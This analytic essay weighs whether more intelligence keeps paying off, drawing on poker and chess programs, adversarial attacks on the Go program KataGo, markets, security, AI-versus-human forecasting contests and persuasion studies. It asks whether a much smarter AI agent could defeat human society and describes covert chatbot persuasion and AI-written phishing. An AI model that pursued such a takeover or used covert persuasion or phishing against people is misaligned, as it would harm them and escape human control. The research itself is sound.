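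In matching pennies, where the first player wins if the two coins match, intelligence helps only when the opponent departs from equilibrium. If the second player shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the first can always show heads and win 60 per cent of the games. People are bad at being random, and in the 1950s David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a simple machine that looked for patterns in its opponents' choices and won about 53 per cent of nearly 10,000 games. A player who tosses the coin can't be exploited, but wins only half the games even against someone who always shows heads.

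The guarantee holds only on average, and it fails if the genius can see the coin before choosing. The player also has to know the equilibrium strategy, which nobody does for chess. Even then, the guaranteed result may be a loss, as it almost certainly is for someone who starts a chess game without a rook.

It doesn't extend to three players either. Suppose three people divide £300 by majority vote. Any two can agree to share the money and leave the third with nothing, so no strategy guarantees a player any money.

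A poker program has nearly reached this ceiling. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, which plays a two-player form of Texas hold 'em with fixed bet sizes. They calculated that even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand from it on average. With a $10 big blind, that is less than one cent a hand, so once an opponent can break even against Cepheus, more intelligence would gain them almost nothing.

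People play much further from equilibrium. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit poker by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, over 120,000 hands. Between sessions it worked out better replies to the bet sizes the professionals had used, which removed weaknesses they might have exploited. Two years later Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player tables, where equilibrium theory gives no guarantee against losing. Its success suggests that near-equilibrium methods can work well without that guarantee.

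### Does the rating gain per doubling shrink?

The average gain from computing power is almost identical in chess and Go. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more rating points in Go, or about 74 per doubling. But computing power explained only 49 per cent of the variation in Go, far less than in chess, so the Go estimate is a less reliable guide to what a given program would gain from a faster machine.

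These averages cover decades of different programs, but tests on a single program show the gain shrinking as thinking time grows. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of experiments by the program's developers, includes older matches in which one copy had eight times as long to think as the other. Starting from 60 seconds per player, the extra time was worth 218 points, or 73 per doubling. Starting from 10 seconds, two results together give about 390 points, or 130 per doubling. Better programs also gain less from extra time. In five-second games, 20 per cent more time was worth 38 points to version 7 but only about 25 to version 15. Guid and Bratko studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the diminishing returns to deeper search also depended on the position and on how well the program judged positions.

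Part of the shrinkage comes from draws. In the 1886 world championship match, 75 per cent of the games had a winner, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), but in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches fewer than 25 per cent of the slow games did. The Stockfish project reports a draw rate approaching 100 per cent between top programs that start from a balanced opening. In its example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, the winner won almost ten times as many games as the loser, but its 58.5 per cent score gives it a lead of only 60 rating points.

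Organisers respond by making the programs start from openings that favour one side, with each program playing both sides. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports a 47 per cent draw rate in that year's final of a major computer chess championship.

The choice of opening changes the measured return to intelligence. Stockfish's developers matched version 17 against version 14, which is about three years older.

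| | 10 seconds per player | 60 seconds per player |
|---|---|---|
| Rating lead, fairly balanced openings | 108 | 72 |
| Rating lead, lopsided openings | 165 | 164 |
| Extra thinking time version 14 needs to draw level | about 6 times | about 16 times |

Version 17's lead shrinks by a third in the longer games when they start from balanced openings, because the older program then plays well enough to draw more of them. The lead doesn't shrink when games start from lopsided openings. So the flattening comes partly from the starting position, which leaves little room for perfect play to improve on good play. People have wrongly predicted before that draws would soon end progress. According to Rebel's *time odds matches*, some people in the 1990s expected every game to be drawn once programs looked 14 half-moves ahead.

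### What a lead is worth in pieces

Handicap matches avoid the draw problem when the opponents are human. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, to play well after giving up a piece at the start. Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, has played three versions. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew a match in which the program started without its queen, though that match was played at a faster speed than the other two.

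| Opponent | Program gives up | Speed | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Club players and masters in Jerusalem | Rook | Slow | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Queen, for a knight | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |

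The third and fourth rows come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which estimates the rating a human needs for an even match against the program in slow chess. That rating is about 2400, the level of an international master, if the program starts without a rook, and about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, if it starts without a knight. The last row comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), which offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead. Several other grandmasters tried, and none came close.

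A perfect opponent would win from the human side of any of these positions, however intelligent the program was, so the program scores only through human mistakes. In the Jerusalem games, nobody beat the program from a rook up with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by the website's analysis tool, and some players lost with more than 90 per cent. The program also has to try to induce those mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in handicap chess the best moves matter much less than creating and maintaining tension. An ordinary rating doesn't measure this skill, and the Leela Chess Zero project expects handicap play to keep improving much faster than normal chess.

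More thinking time helps the weaker player. A chess program playing without one of its rooks performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in slow games, although it moved quickly in both. Its human opponents therefore played nearly 600 points better when they started with 90 minutes instead of three.

### Beating a program that beats everyone

KataGo, a Go program, plays far above the best humans. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it, and these won more than 97 per cent of their games against it at superhuman settings. In the main attack, the opponent lures KataGo into building a group of stones in a ring, then slowly surrounds the group. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the group. The same attack, without further training, also worked on other superhuman Go programs.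 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

The attackers were not better at Go in general. Human amateurs easily beat the first ones, so the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the attacker. A rating system that gives each player a single number cannot describe this loop, because it always favours the higher-rated player.

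Attempts to repair KataGo helped only partly. Its developer added examples of the attack to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version, down from 97 per cent before the repairs. Further training and extra search did not remove the weakness either. Another attacker won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

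A perfect player would have no such weakness, so these results show that KataGo is further from perfect than its rating suggests. They also show that a much less capable player can win if it has time to study one fixed opponent. The attackers could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it couldn't learn from its losses. Libratus did learn between sessions, which made it much harder for the professionals to exploit a weakness they had found.

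### Markets and computer security

In financial markets, an advantage shrinks as others discover it. If a trader notices that a share usually rises on Mondays, she can buy it on Fridays. Once many people do the same, the price rises on Friday instead and the profit disappears. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) studied 97 published patterns that had predicted share returns. Profits from trading on these patterns were 58 per cent lower after publication than in the original data. They were already 26 per cent lower after the original data ended but before publication, so up to 26 points of the 58-point fall may be because some patterns were partly flukes.

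An advantage lasts longer if it is secret, but trading on it moves the price. Suppose a fund knows that a share is 1 per cent too cheap, and every £1 million it buys raises the price of the whole purchase by 0.1 per cent. Its profit peaks at £25,000, when it buys £5 million. If the share is 2 per cent too cheap, the fund does best to buy £10 million, and it makes £100,000. Finding a mispricing twice as large quadruples the profit, so better judgement can have increasing returns in a market even though the profit from each discovery is limited.

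Computer security is lopsided in a different way, because an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to remove them all. Take a program with 100 flaws. The defender finds and repairs each with probability $d$, and the attacker then finds each remaining flaw with probability $a$. The chance of a break-in is

$$1 - \big(1 - a(1-d)\big)^{100}$$

If the attacker and the defender each find one flaw in a thousand, the chance of a break-in is about 10 per cent. If each finds one in ten, or nine in ten, a break-in is almost certain. If each finds 999 in 1,000, the chance is about 10 per cent again. Equal progress by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A small lead still matters when both sides find nearly every flaw. If the attacker finds 999 in 1,000 and the defender only 99 in 100, the chance rises to 63 per cent. The model assumes that the defender searches first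 and that repairs create no new flaws, but both assumptions are often false.

Formal verification can remove whole classes of flaws. In 2009 an Australian team led by Gerwin Klein completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core written in about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, no attacker can exploit a departure from the specification, however intelligent the attacker is. This guarantee is like that of an equilibrium strategy, and its conditions are just as important. The specification may omit something, the hardware may not behave as the proof assumes, and an attacker can still trick an employee into handing over a password. Verification takes a lot of effort, so most software is unverified, though AI systems that write machine-checked proofs could reduce that effort.

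### A chess opponent or a crowd?

Whether a much smarter agent could defeat a human society depends partly on which of these contests the conflict resembles. The handicap matches are evidence in the agent's favour, because they show that a large lead in skill can make up for a large shortage of material when the less skilled side has to make many hard decisions quickly.

But a society can use tools that Nakamura couldn't. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may consult programs. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, held before strong programs existed, with twelve more wins than losses. Top games now nearly always end in draws. A person with a good program can hold out against anyone, because chess leaves the defender some margin for error. More computing can also make up for an older program,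 as when Stockfish 14 drew level with a newer one by thinking 16 times as long. People with somewhat weaker AI and far more computers might hold out in the same way, provided that the tools work for them and don't share a blind spot like KataGo's.

Outnumbering an opponent helps less on its own. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a single game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet with help from young experts and computers. He won after four months, and said he had put more effort into it than into any other game. But a society can try many defences at once, while the crowd had to agree on one move at a time. A society can also slow the contest down, change the rules or refuse to play, none of which a chess player can do.

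Allies can also help the agent. Conflicts among people are rarely two-sided or zero-sum, so the agent may have something to offer some groups against others, as in the vote over £300. For the same reason, no equilibrium strategy guarantees that a society will keep what it has.

Practice helps both sides. Leela's handicap bots had played more than a million games by December 2025, and the Go attackers could practice against an exact copy of their target. But no agent can replay a conflict with a whole society. Xiong had a losing record on his first day against the queen-for-knight bot and finished ahead only after playing more games. A society can learn from its defeats this way only if it survives the early ones.

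## Are forecasting and persuasion already near their limits?

Chess programs overtook the best people in the 1990s, Go programs did so twenty years later, and both have kept improving since. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that forecasting and persuasion would turn out differently. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they said they think AI can far surpass people in relatively few kinds of mental work. In many others, they argue, trained people already make few errors beyond those caused by chance.

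As examples, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their self-interest. They were most confident that this would hold for teams of people using simple software.

### Evolution and tools

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where being the best possible forecaster brought no benefit. He therefore saw no reason for evolution to have stopped exactly at the optimum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that by human ability they mean what people can do with their training, knowledge and tools, which depends little on what evolved on the savanna. They also think the irreducible error can change, since better polls make elections easier to predict.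 They claim that enormous amounts of calculation give a machine a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting, where they think a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the useful information from the available data.

Alexander's argument shows that people didn't evolve to forecast, but not that their forecasts are far from the best possible. People didn't evolve to play noughts and crosses either, yet most adults can play it perfectly because the game is so simple. The appeal to tools also has a weakness. A team that may use any AI can copy the AI's forecasts and never fall behind, so the prediction would be true however well AI forecasts. It is evidence about the limits of AI only if the team's tools are simple, as in the original essay.

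### How to score a forecast

A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance isn't wrong if the day stays dry, so contests need a way to grade probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For $N$ yes-or-no questions it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. LSE's *Who is the better forecaster* (2023) gives the two extremes, 0 for perfect accuracy and 1 for the worst possible. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

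Suppose an event has probability $q$, given everything that anyone could know beforehand. A forecaster who says $p$ can expect a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $q(1-q)$ is irreducible error, like that in the forecasts of people's lives, so a better forecaster can reduce only $(p-q)^2$. If $q$ is 80 per cent, a perfect forecaster scores 0.16 on average, while one who says 70 per cent scores 0.17. An error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score, which luck easily hides. Over 50 questions like this one, the forecaster who always says 70 per cent beats the perfect forecaster about one time in five. The perfect forecaster's lead reaches two standard errors only after about 250 questions.

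A score also doesn't show how close it is to the ceiling, because nobody observes $q$. A perfect forecaster would average 0.12 if the more likely outcome of every event had an 86 per cent chance, but a mediocre forecaster might get the same average on much easier questions.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares people with AI systems on a logarithmic scale. On a yes-or-no question, the score of side A against side B is

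$$100 \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that each side gave to what actually happened. A lead of 20 points means giving the true outcome about 22 per cent more probability on average, such as 61 per cent against 50.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

Since 2024 Metaculus has run contests between its professional forecasters and AI bots, most of which combine a language model with software that searches for news and guides the model's reasoning. In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other questions, so that lucky guesses on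 the shared ones wouldn't affect the choice.

The scores below come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bots' score against professionals | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
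| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

In summer 2026 the professionals gave the true outcomes only about 0.3 per cent more probability than the bots. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much 93.5 per cent of the time. The last interval in the table, which is calculated from that figure, is wide enough that either side could have been several points better. The bots made no clear progress against the professionals over the first four contests, so the gap narrowed suddenly, between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

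The professionals still did better as individuals. If everyone had competed alone, they would have taken nine of the top ten places in spring 2026 and six in the summer, including the first four. Adding more bots to a team didn't help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 because the weaker ones lowered the average.

The Metaculus Cup is open to people and machines and has about 50 questions each season. In spring 2026 people took the first two places, and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September AI systems came first and second, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that no AI had won before. Luck matters a great deal over 50 questions, and only two of the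 people in the spring's top ten were still in the top ten partway through the summer. But the result wasn't one entrant's fluke, because de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that bots held five of the top ten places in late August. A year earlier de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with Preseen, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

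A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute benchmark that measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions often concern one-off events, so looking up past frequencies helps less.

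However, the Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it extrapolated statistically from them to newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that these people had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams. As the company points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, nobody has yet tested AI systems against such teams on the same questions under the same rules. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams.

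AI has therefore caught up with very good human forecasters but not clearly passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 prediction still holds as worded, though someone who read it then might not have expected AI to catch up within a year.

### A shared ceiling or a crossing point?

Parity could mean that people and AI have both reached the limit of what anyone can foresee, or that AI has only matched people on its way to surpassing them. A few months of equal scores would fit either explanation. Alexander therefore treats forecasting as a test of whether the human level is special. If AI levels off there, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for the near future. If it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. He wrote in July 2026 that the answer should start to become clear within a year and be decisive within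 two.

Daniel Reeves expects a ceiling on forecasting skill. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, from his newsletter AGI Friday, he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. He and his colleagues once tested prediction markets against simple statistical models for American football, baseball and film revenues, and found the markets only slightly more accurate. A match between two good teams is close to a coin toss, so even an excellent forecaster can do little better than a rule of thumb. Reeves thinks AI may become slightly better than people at forecasting, but not much better within the next couple of years.

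Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is unusually hard to predict because its organisers want it to be. American leagues limit what teams can spend on players and let weak teams choose new players first, which keeps the teams evenly matched. In Reeves's sports data, the markets improved on always forecasting 50 per cent by 0.04 Brier points. Metaculus professionals improve on it by 0.13, mostly on world affairs. That is about three times the improvement that would be possible if the limit in sport applied to all forecasting.

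He then estimated how good AI forecasting might become, using a scale on which an average person scores about 0, Metaculus professionals 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Each estimate assumes that AI's eventual lead over the best people will match some earlier lead. Samotsvety, in the second row, is a team of highly successful forecasters.

| AI's eventual lead is as large as that of | Score | Probability the AI would give, on average, to what happens when a market says 50% |
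|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs over grandmasters | 85 | 62% |

Alexander calls this napkin arithmetic, and the chess row is the weakest because chess has no built-in randomness. He also put the programs' lead at about three pawns, less than the rook that Leela gave Nakamura as a handicap in blitz. He puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go well beyond the human level, by which he means a gain of only 4 to 12 percentage points. Reeves expects AI to be "slightly" superhuman, so their views are closer than the titles of their posts suggest.

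Even 4 points may be a larger advantage than it sounds. Suppose that on questions where the market's estimate is 50 per cent, an AI's estimate is 64 per cent half the time and 36 per cent the other half, and that the AI's estimates are accurate. When an event happens, the AI will have given it 64 per cent in 64 per cent of cases and 36 per cent in the rest. That averages 54 per cent, 4 points above the market's estimate. An AI in the table's first row might therefore be finding odds of nearly two to one on questions the market treats as coin tosses. A gambler who followed it, betting at even odds and staking by Kelly's rule, would typically double her money about every 17 bets, as long as others kept accepting them.

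Some people do seem to be making money this way. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, though he didn't expect to repeat it because the easy bets had gone and rival bots were arriving. People whose bots lost money have less reason to tell a blogger about it, and part of the profit comes from speed, since an AI can check hundreds of neglected markets a week. But *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A ceiling near the market price would produce this result, but so would a short test in which a few forecasters were slightly better than the market, because detecting a small lead takes many questions.

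A reply in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog suggests another way to look for a ceiling. If the best people were near a limit, their abilities would cluster just below it. Scores from spring 2026 can't show whether this is happening. The nine best professionals had similar averages, between 20.6 and 25.3 points, but the margin of error on each was about six points or more, and Metaculus had selected these people for being good, so their scores could be close together without a ceiling. A better test would be to average the professionals' forecasts with the bots'. If the combined forecasts scored much better than either group's alone, each group must have missed something the other captured, and neither could be at the limit.

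Forecasts about AI offer some evidence that forecasting can still improve. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. One surprise proves little, and some experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is a real anomaly. But chance pushes errors in both directions, so if forecasters keep missing in the same direction, a better forecaster could remove part of their error.

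The contests also test something narrower than what an agent needs. An agent choosing between plans needs to know what will happen if it acts in a certain way, but most contest questions are only about what will happen. In about 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander in November 2026 that they thought the systems still trailed the best people at conditional forecasting. Such forecasts are hard to check in the real world, because only one of the alternatives happens. The Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, much as the parallel music markets let researchers rerun history.

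Reeves also objects that forecasting is a poor guide to other skills, even if he is right about the ceiling. AI can't be expected to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game in which the players make no choices, but nobody concludes from this that AI will be weak. He thinks chess, mathematics and programming are more typical of what people care about, and that AI will eventually become far better than people at most things apart from forecasting.

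A clear win for AI in Alexander's test would be much more informative than a plateau. Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting because they thought chance dominated it, so a plateau there would be weak evidence about fields where chance matters less. A clear win would show room for improvement even where well-informed sceptics had expected almost none.

Even without further progress, AI that matches human superforecasters makes forecasting more useful because it is faster and cheaper. Alexander asked one of the new systems whether a project to halve the rate of colds by 2040 would succeed. It read 212 sources and estimated a 7 per cent chance. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. Another company's AI estimated 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster estimated between 5 and 10 per cent. Hiring a team of superforecasters to answer the same question might take weeks and cost thousands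 of dollars. Most of this gain comes from the system's speed and the ability to copy it, rather than from greater intelligence.

### Persuasion experiments

Early experiments on persuasion seemed to support a ceiling. *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 messages on ten American political issues, written by 24 language models of very different sizes, in a randomised experiment with 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. This advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and size made no statistically significant difference once the researchers adjusted for these. The leading models already did both almost perfectly, so making them larger was unlikely to help much.

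But the experiment measured returns to size on a task that leaves little room for skill. Someone who sends a single written message can't answer objections or find out what the reader cares about. Similarly, starting chess games from balanced openings hides much of the difference in strength between a good program and a better one.

Conversations give a persuader more opportunities to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive when given better instructions. Both had larger effects than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. The successful methods worked mainly by getting the models to offer more facts and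 evidence, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

These results count heavily against the idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion in general. Debate champions and canvassers are the trained people a sceptic would want to compare with AI, and the donors gave real money. AI Impacts thought it plausible that chaos in the brain sets a fairly low limit on persuasion, but any such limit is still some way above professional canvassers. The threefold ratio doesn't show how much further persuasion could improve, because three times a small effect may still be small. Much of AI's lead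 may also come from patience and instant recall of facts rather than a deeper understanding of people. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves wondered how far to allow for minor human failings such as limited patience.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

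So the same technology can be very persuasive or have almost no effect, depending on the situation. One likely reason for the weak covert effect is that the chatbot made its case only when the topic arose. Another is that someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may barely notice a remark about economic policy, while someone who has agreed to hear an argument will consider its evidence. If limited exposure is the main reason, a chatbot that raised the subject more often would have more influence. If the main reason is inattention, greater intelligence would add little until the AI found a way to hold people's attention, which they partly control.

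### Acting against one's own interest

None of these experiments directly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, which covered only getting people to act against their own self-interest. They limited it this way because they thought participants in earlier tests had too little to lose. In a Google DeepMind evaluation, for example, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, so donating the bonus doesn't show that an AI could talk anyone into something harmful.

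The same objection applies to the donations in the 2026 study. Donors lose money but may be glad they gave it, and people who change their opinion on economic policy lose nothing by it. Someone could therefore accept all the new findings and still hold that AI won't be better than a skilled human at getting people to harm themselves.

Fraud comes closer to a test, because the victim does lose by complying. In a 2024 study, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent 101 people emails designed to get them to click on a link. Ordinary spam got 12 per cent of its recipients to click, while messages by human experts and messages that an AI had researched and written by itself each got 54 per cent. The AI matched the experts using models older than those of 2026, but a victim loses far less by clicking a link than by handing over their savings.

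The condition is also hard to apply. A person who buys worthless shares because a persuasive caller promised large profits believes that the purchase is in her interest. To get people to act against their interests, a persuader will usually have to mislead them about the facts, and the 2025 conversations show that methods that make AI more persuasive can also make it less accurate. Her defences also differ from chance, because she can ask a friend, wait a week or hang up, and she is more likely to do so when a lot of money is at stake. Those defences may hold however skilled the persuader is, but Narayanan and Kapoor gave a different reason for the prediction, that human persuaders are already close to the irreducible error.

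Researchers could measure this without hurting anyone by giving people money to keep, then having an AI or an expert negotiator try to talk them into giving it up for nothing in return. They could repeat the experiment with £1, £10 and £100. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction implies that AI would do no better than the expert when the sum was large enough to matter. If the AI kept the nearly threefold lead it had over the canvassers as the sums rose, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

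## Does intelligence matter less for long-term plans?

Most forecasting contests cover the next few months, but a government choosing an energy policy may wait a decade to learn whether it chose well. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the Harvard computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that superior intelligence helps least with such long-term decisions. They were responding to the fear that an AI with its own long-term goals could defeat humanity. They expected AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubted that it would gain a large advantage in strategy.

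### Why the gains might peak in the middle

Barak and Edelman's argument starts from the predictability horizon. Sophisticated models beat simple rules by a wide margin on short-range forecasts, but the margin shrinks as forecasts extend further ahead. Beyond the horizon, a rule of thumb that takes only modest skill to apply predicts as well as any other method. Barak and Edelman quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip both "clocklike" questions, which simple rules can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer.

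A small model shows the same pattern. Suppose demand for a company's product varies around a long-run average. Each year a fifth of any gap from the average fades, while new shocks open new gaps. We can compare the forecasts of an expert who knows how fast gaps fade with two rules of thumb, "demand will stay as it is now" and "demand will be average". Let $r = 0.8^h$ be the share of today's gap left after $h$ years. As a fraction of demand's long-run variance, the mean squared error is $1 - r^2$ for the expert, $2(1-r)$ for the no-change rule and 1 for the average rule.

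| Years ahead | No-change rule | Average rule | Expert | Expert's lead over the better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The lead peaks about three years ahead, and by ten years it has almost gone.

Distance in time is only a rough guide to where the peak falls. The number of 40-year-olds in 2050 is easier to forecast than next month's share prices, and AI Impacts suggests adjusting the horizon for how chaotic the system is. The model also measures accuracy rather than money, and a tiny edge can be valuable when the stakes are high. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated in 2008 that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive in America with the most talented would raise the company's value by only 0.016 per cent, which is $80 million for a company worth $500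 billion.

### An AI chief executive or an AI adviser

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if others can judge the work when it is delivered, as with software or a bridge design. A goal is long-term if nobody can judge the strategy confidently until someone has carried it out. They think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by short-term AIs. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

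In the human-led firm, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains the benefit in terms people can check. It might propose selling a product at a loss to win market share, and the chief executive would decide. An AI chief executive would have an advantage only if it could find strategies that can't be justified in such terms. Barak and Edelman compare these to a queen sacrifice in chess that works because there is a good reply to every possible response. The board would have to follow the plan blindly to the end, since the benefits might appear only then. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such plans work in the real world, where too many unpredictable things happen between moves.

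But an AI chief executive need not commit to a long plan. It could revise its strategy every week, and long-term success would then depend on many short-term decisions, which Barak and Edelman expect AI to be good at. They answer that a firm run by a human would have equally good AI for those decisions. So the disagreement is about how much a firm loses by keeping a person in charge.

In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but Barak and Edelman presume that the human would now add nothing. In business, though, a person may know things the AI doesn't, such as which promises the staff will believe. People can also check many ideas they could never have found. Undergraduates learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover. If most good strategies can be explained in this way, the firm with the human chief executive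 loses little except time.

### The Swedish test scores

As evidence about people, Barak and Edelman cite a study by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues that linked Swedish men's later careers to the tests they took on entering the army. The tests use a nine-point scale with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
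|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

People whose jobs require the longest-term planning earn more than doctors and economists but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if leading a company or a country depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. Chief executives of large firms score only 0.85 standard deviations above average.

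However, employers choose leaders for many traits at once. If large firms picked the most suitable man in every thousand, those men would average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. An average of 0.85 in intelligence would then imply a correlation of about 0.25 between intelligence and suitability. A Swedish study of 1.3 million men by Renée Adams and colleagues is consistent with selection on many traits. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, but in the top 5 per cent on a combination of cognitive ability, other psychological traits and height.

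A correlation of 0.25 gives Barak and Edelman real but limited support. If the relationship stayed linear far beyond the human range, someone ten standard deviations above average in intelligence and average in everything else would be 2.5 standard deviations above average in suitability. That is higher than 99 per cent of men but lower than the typical large-firm chief executive in this example. Nobody knows whether the relationship would stay linear, and an AI need not be average at everything else.

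The scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7. One might expect them to fall if longer horizons and larger numbers of people made intelligence less useful. Scores may be higher at large firms because these firms attract more candidates and can insist on more of every trait.

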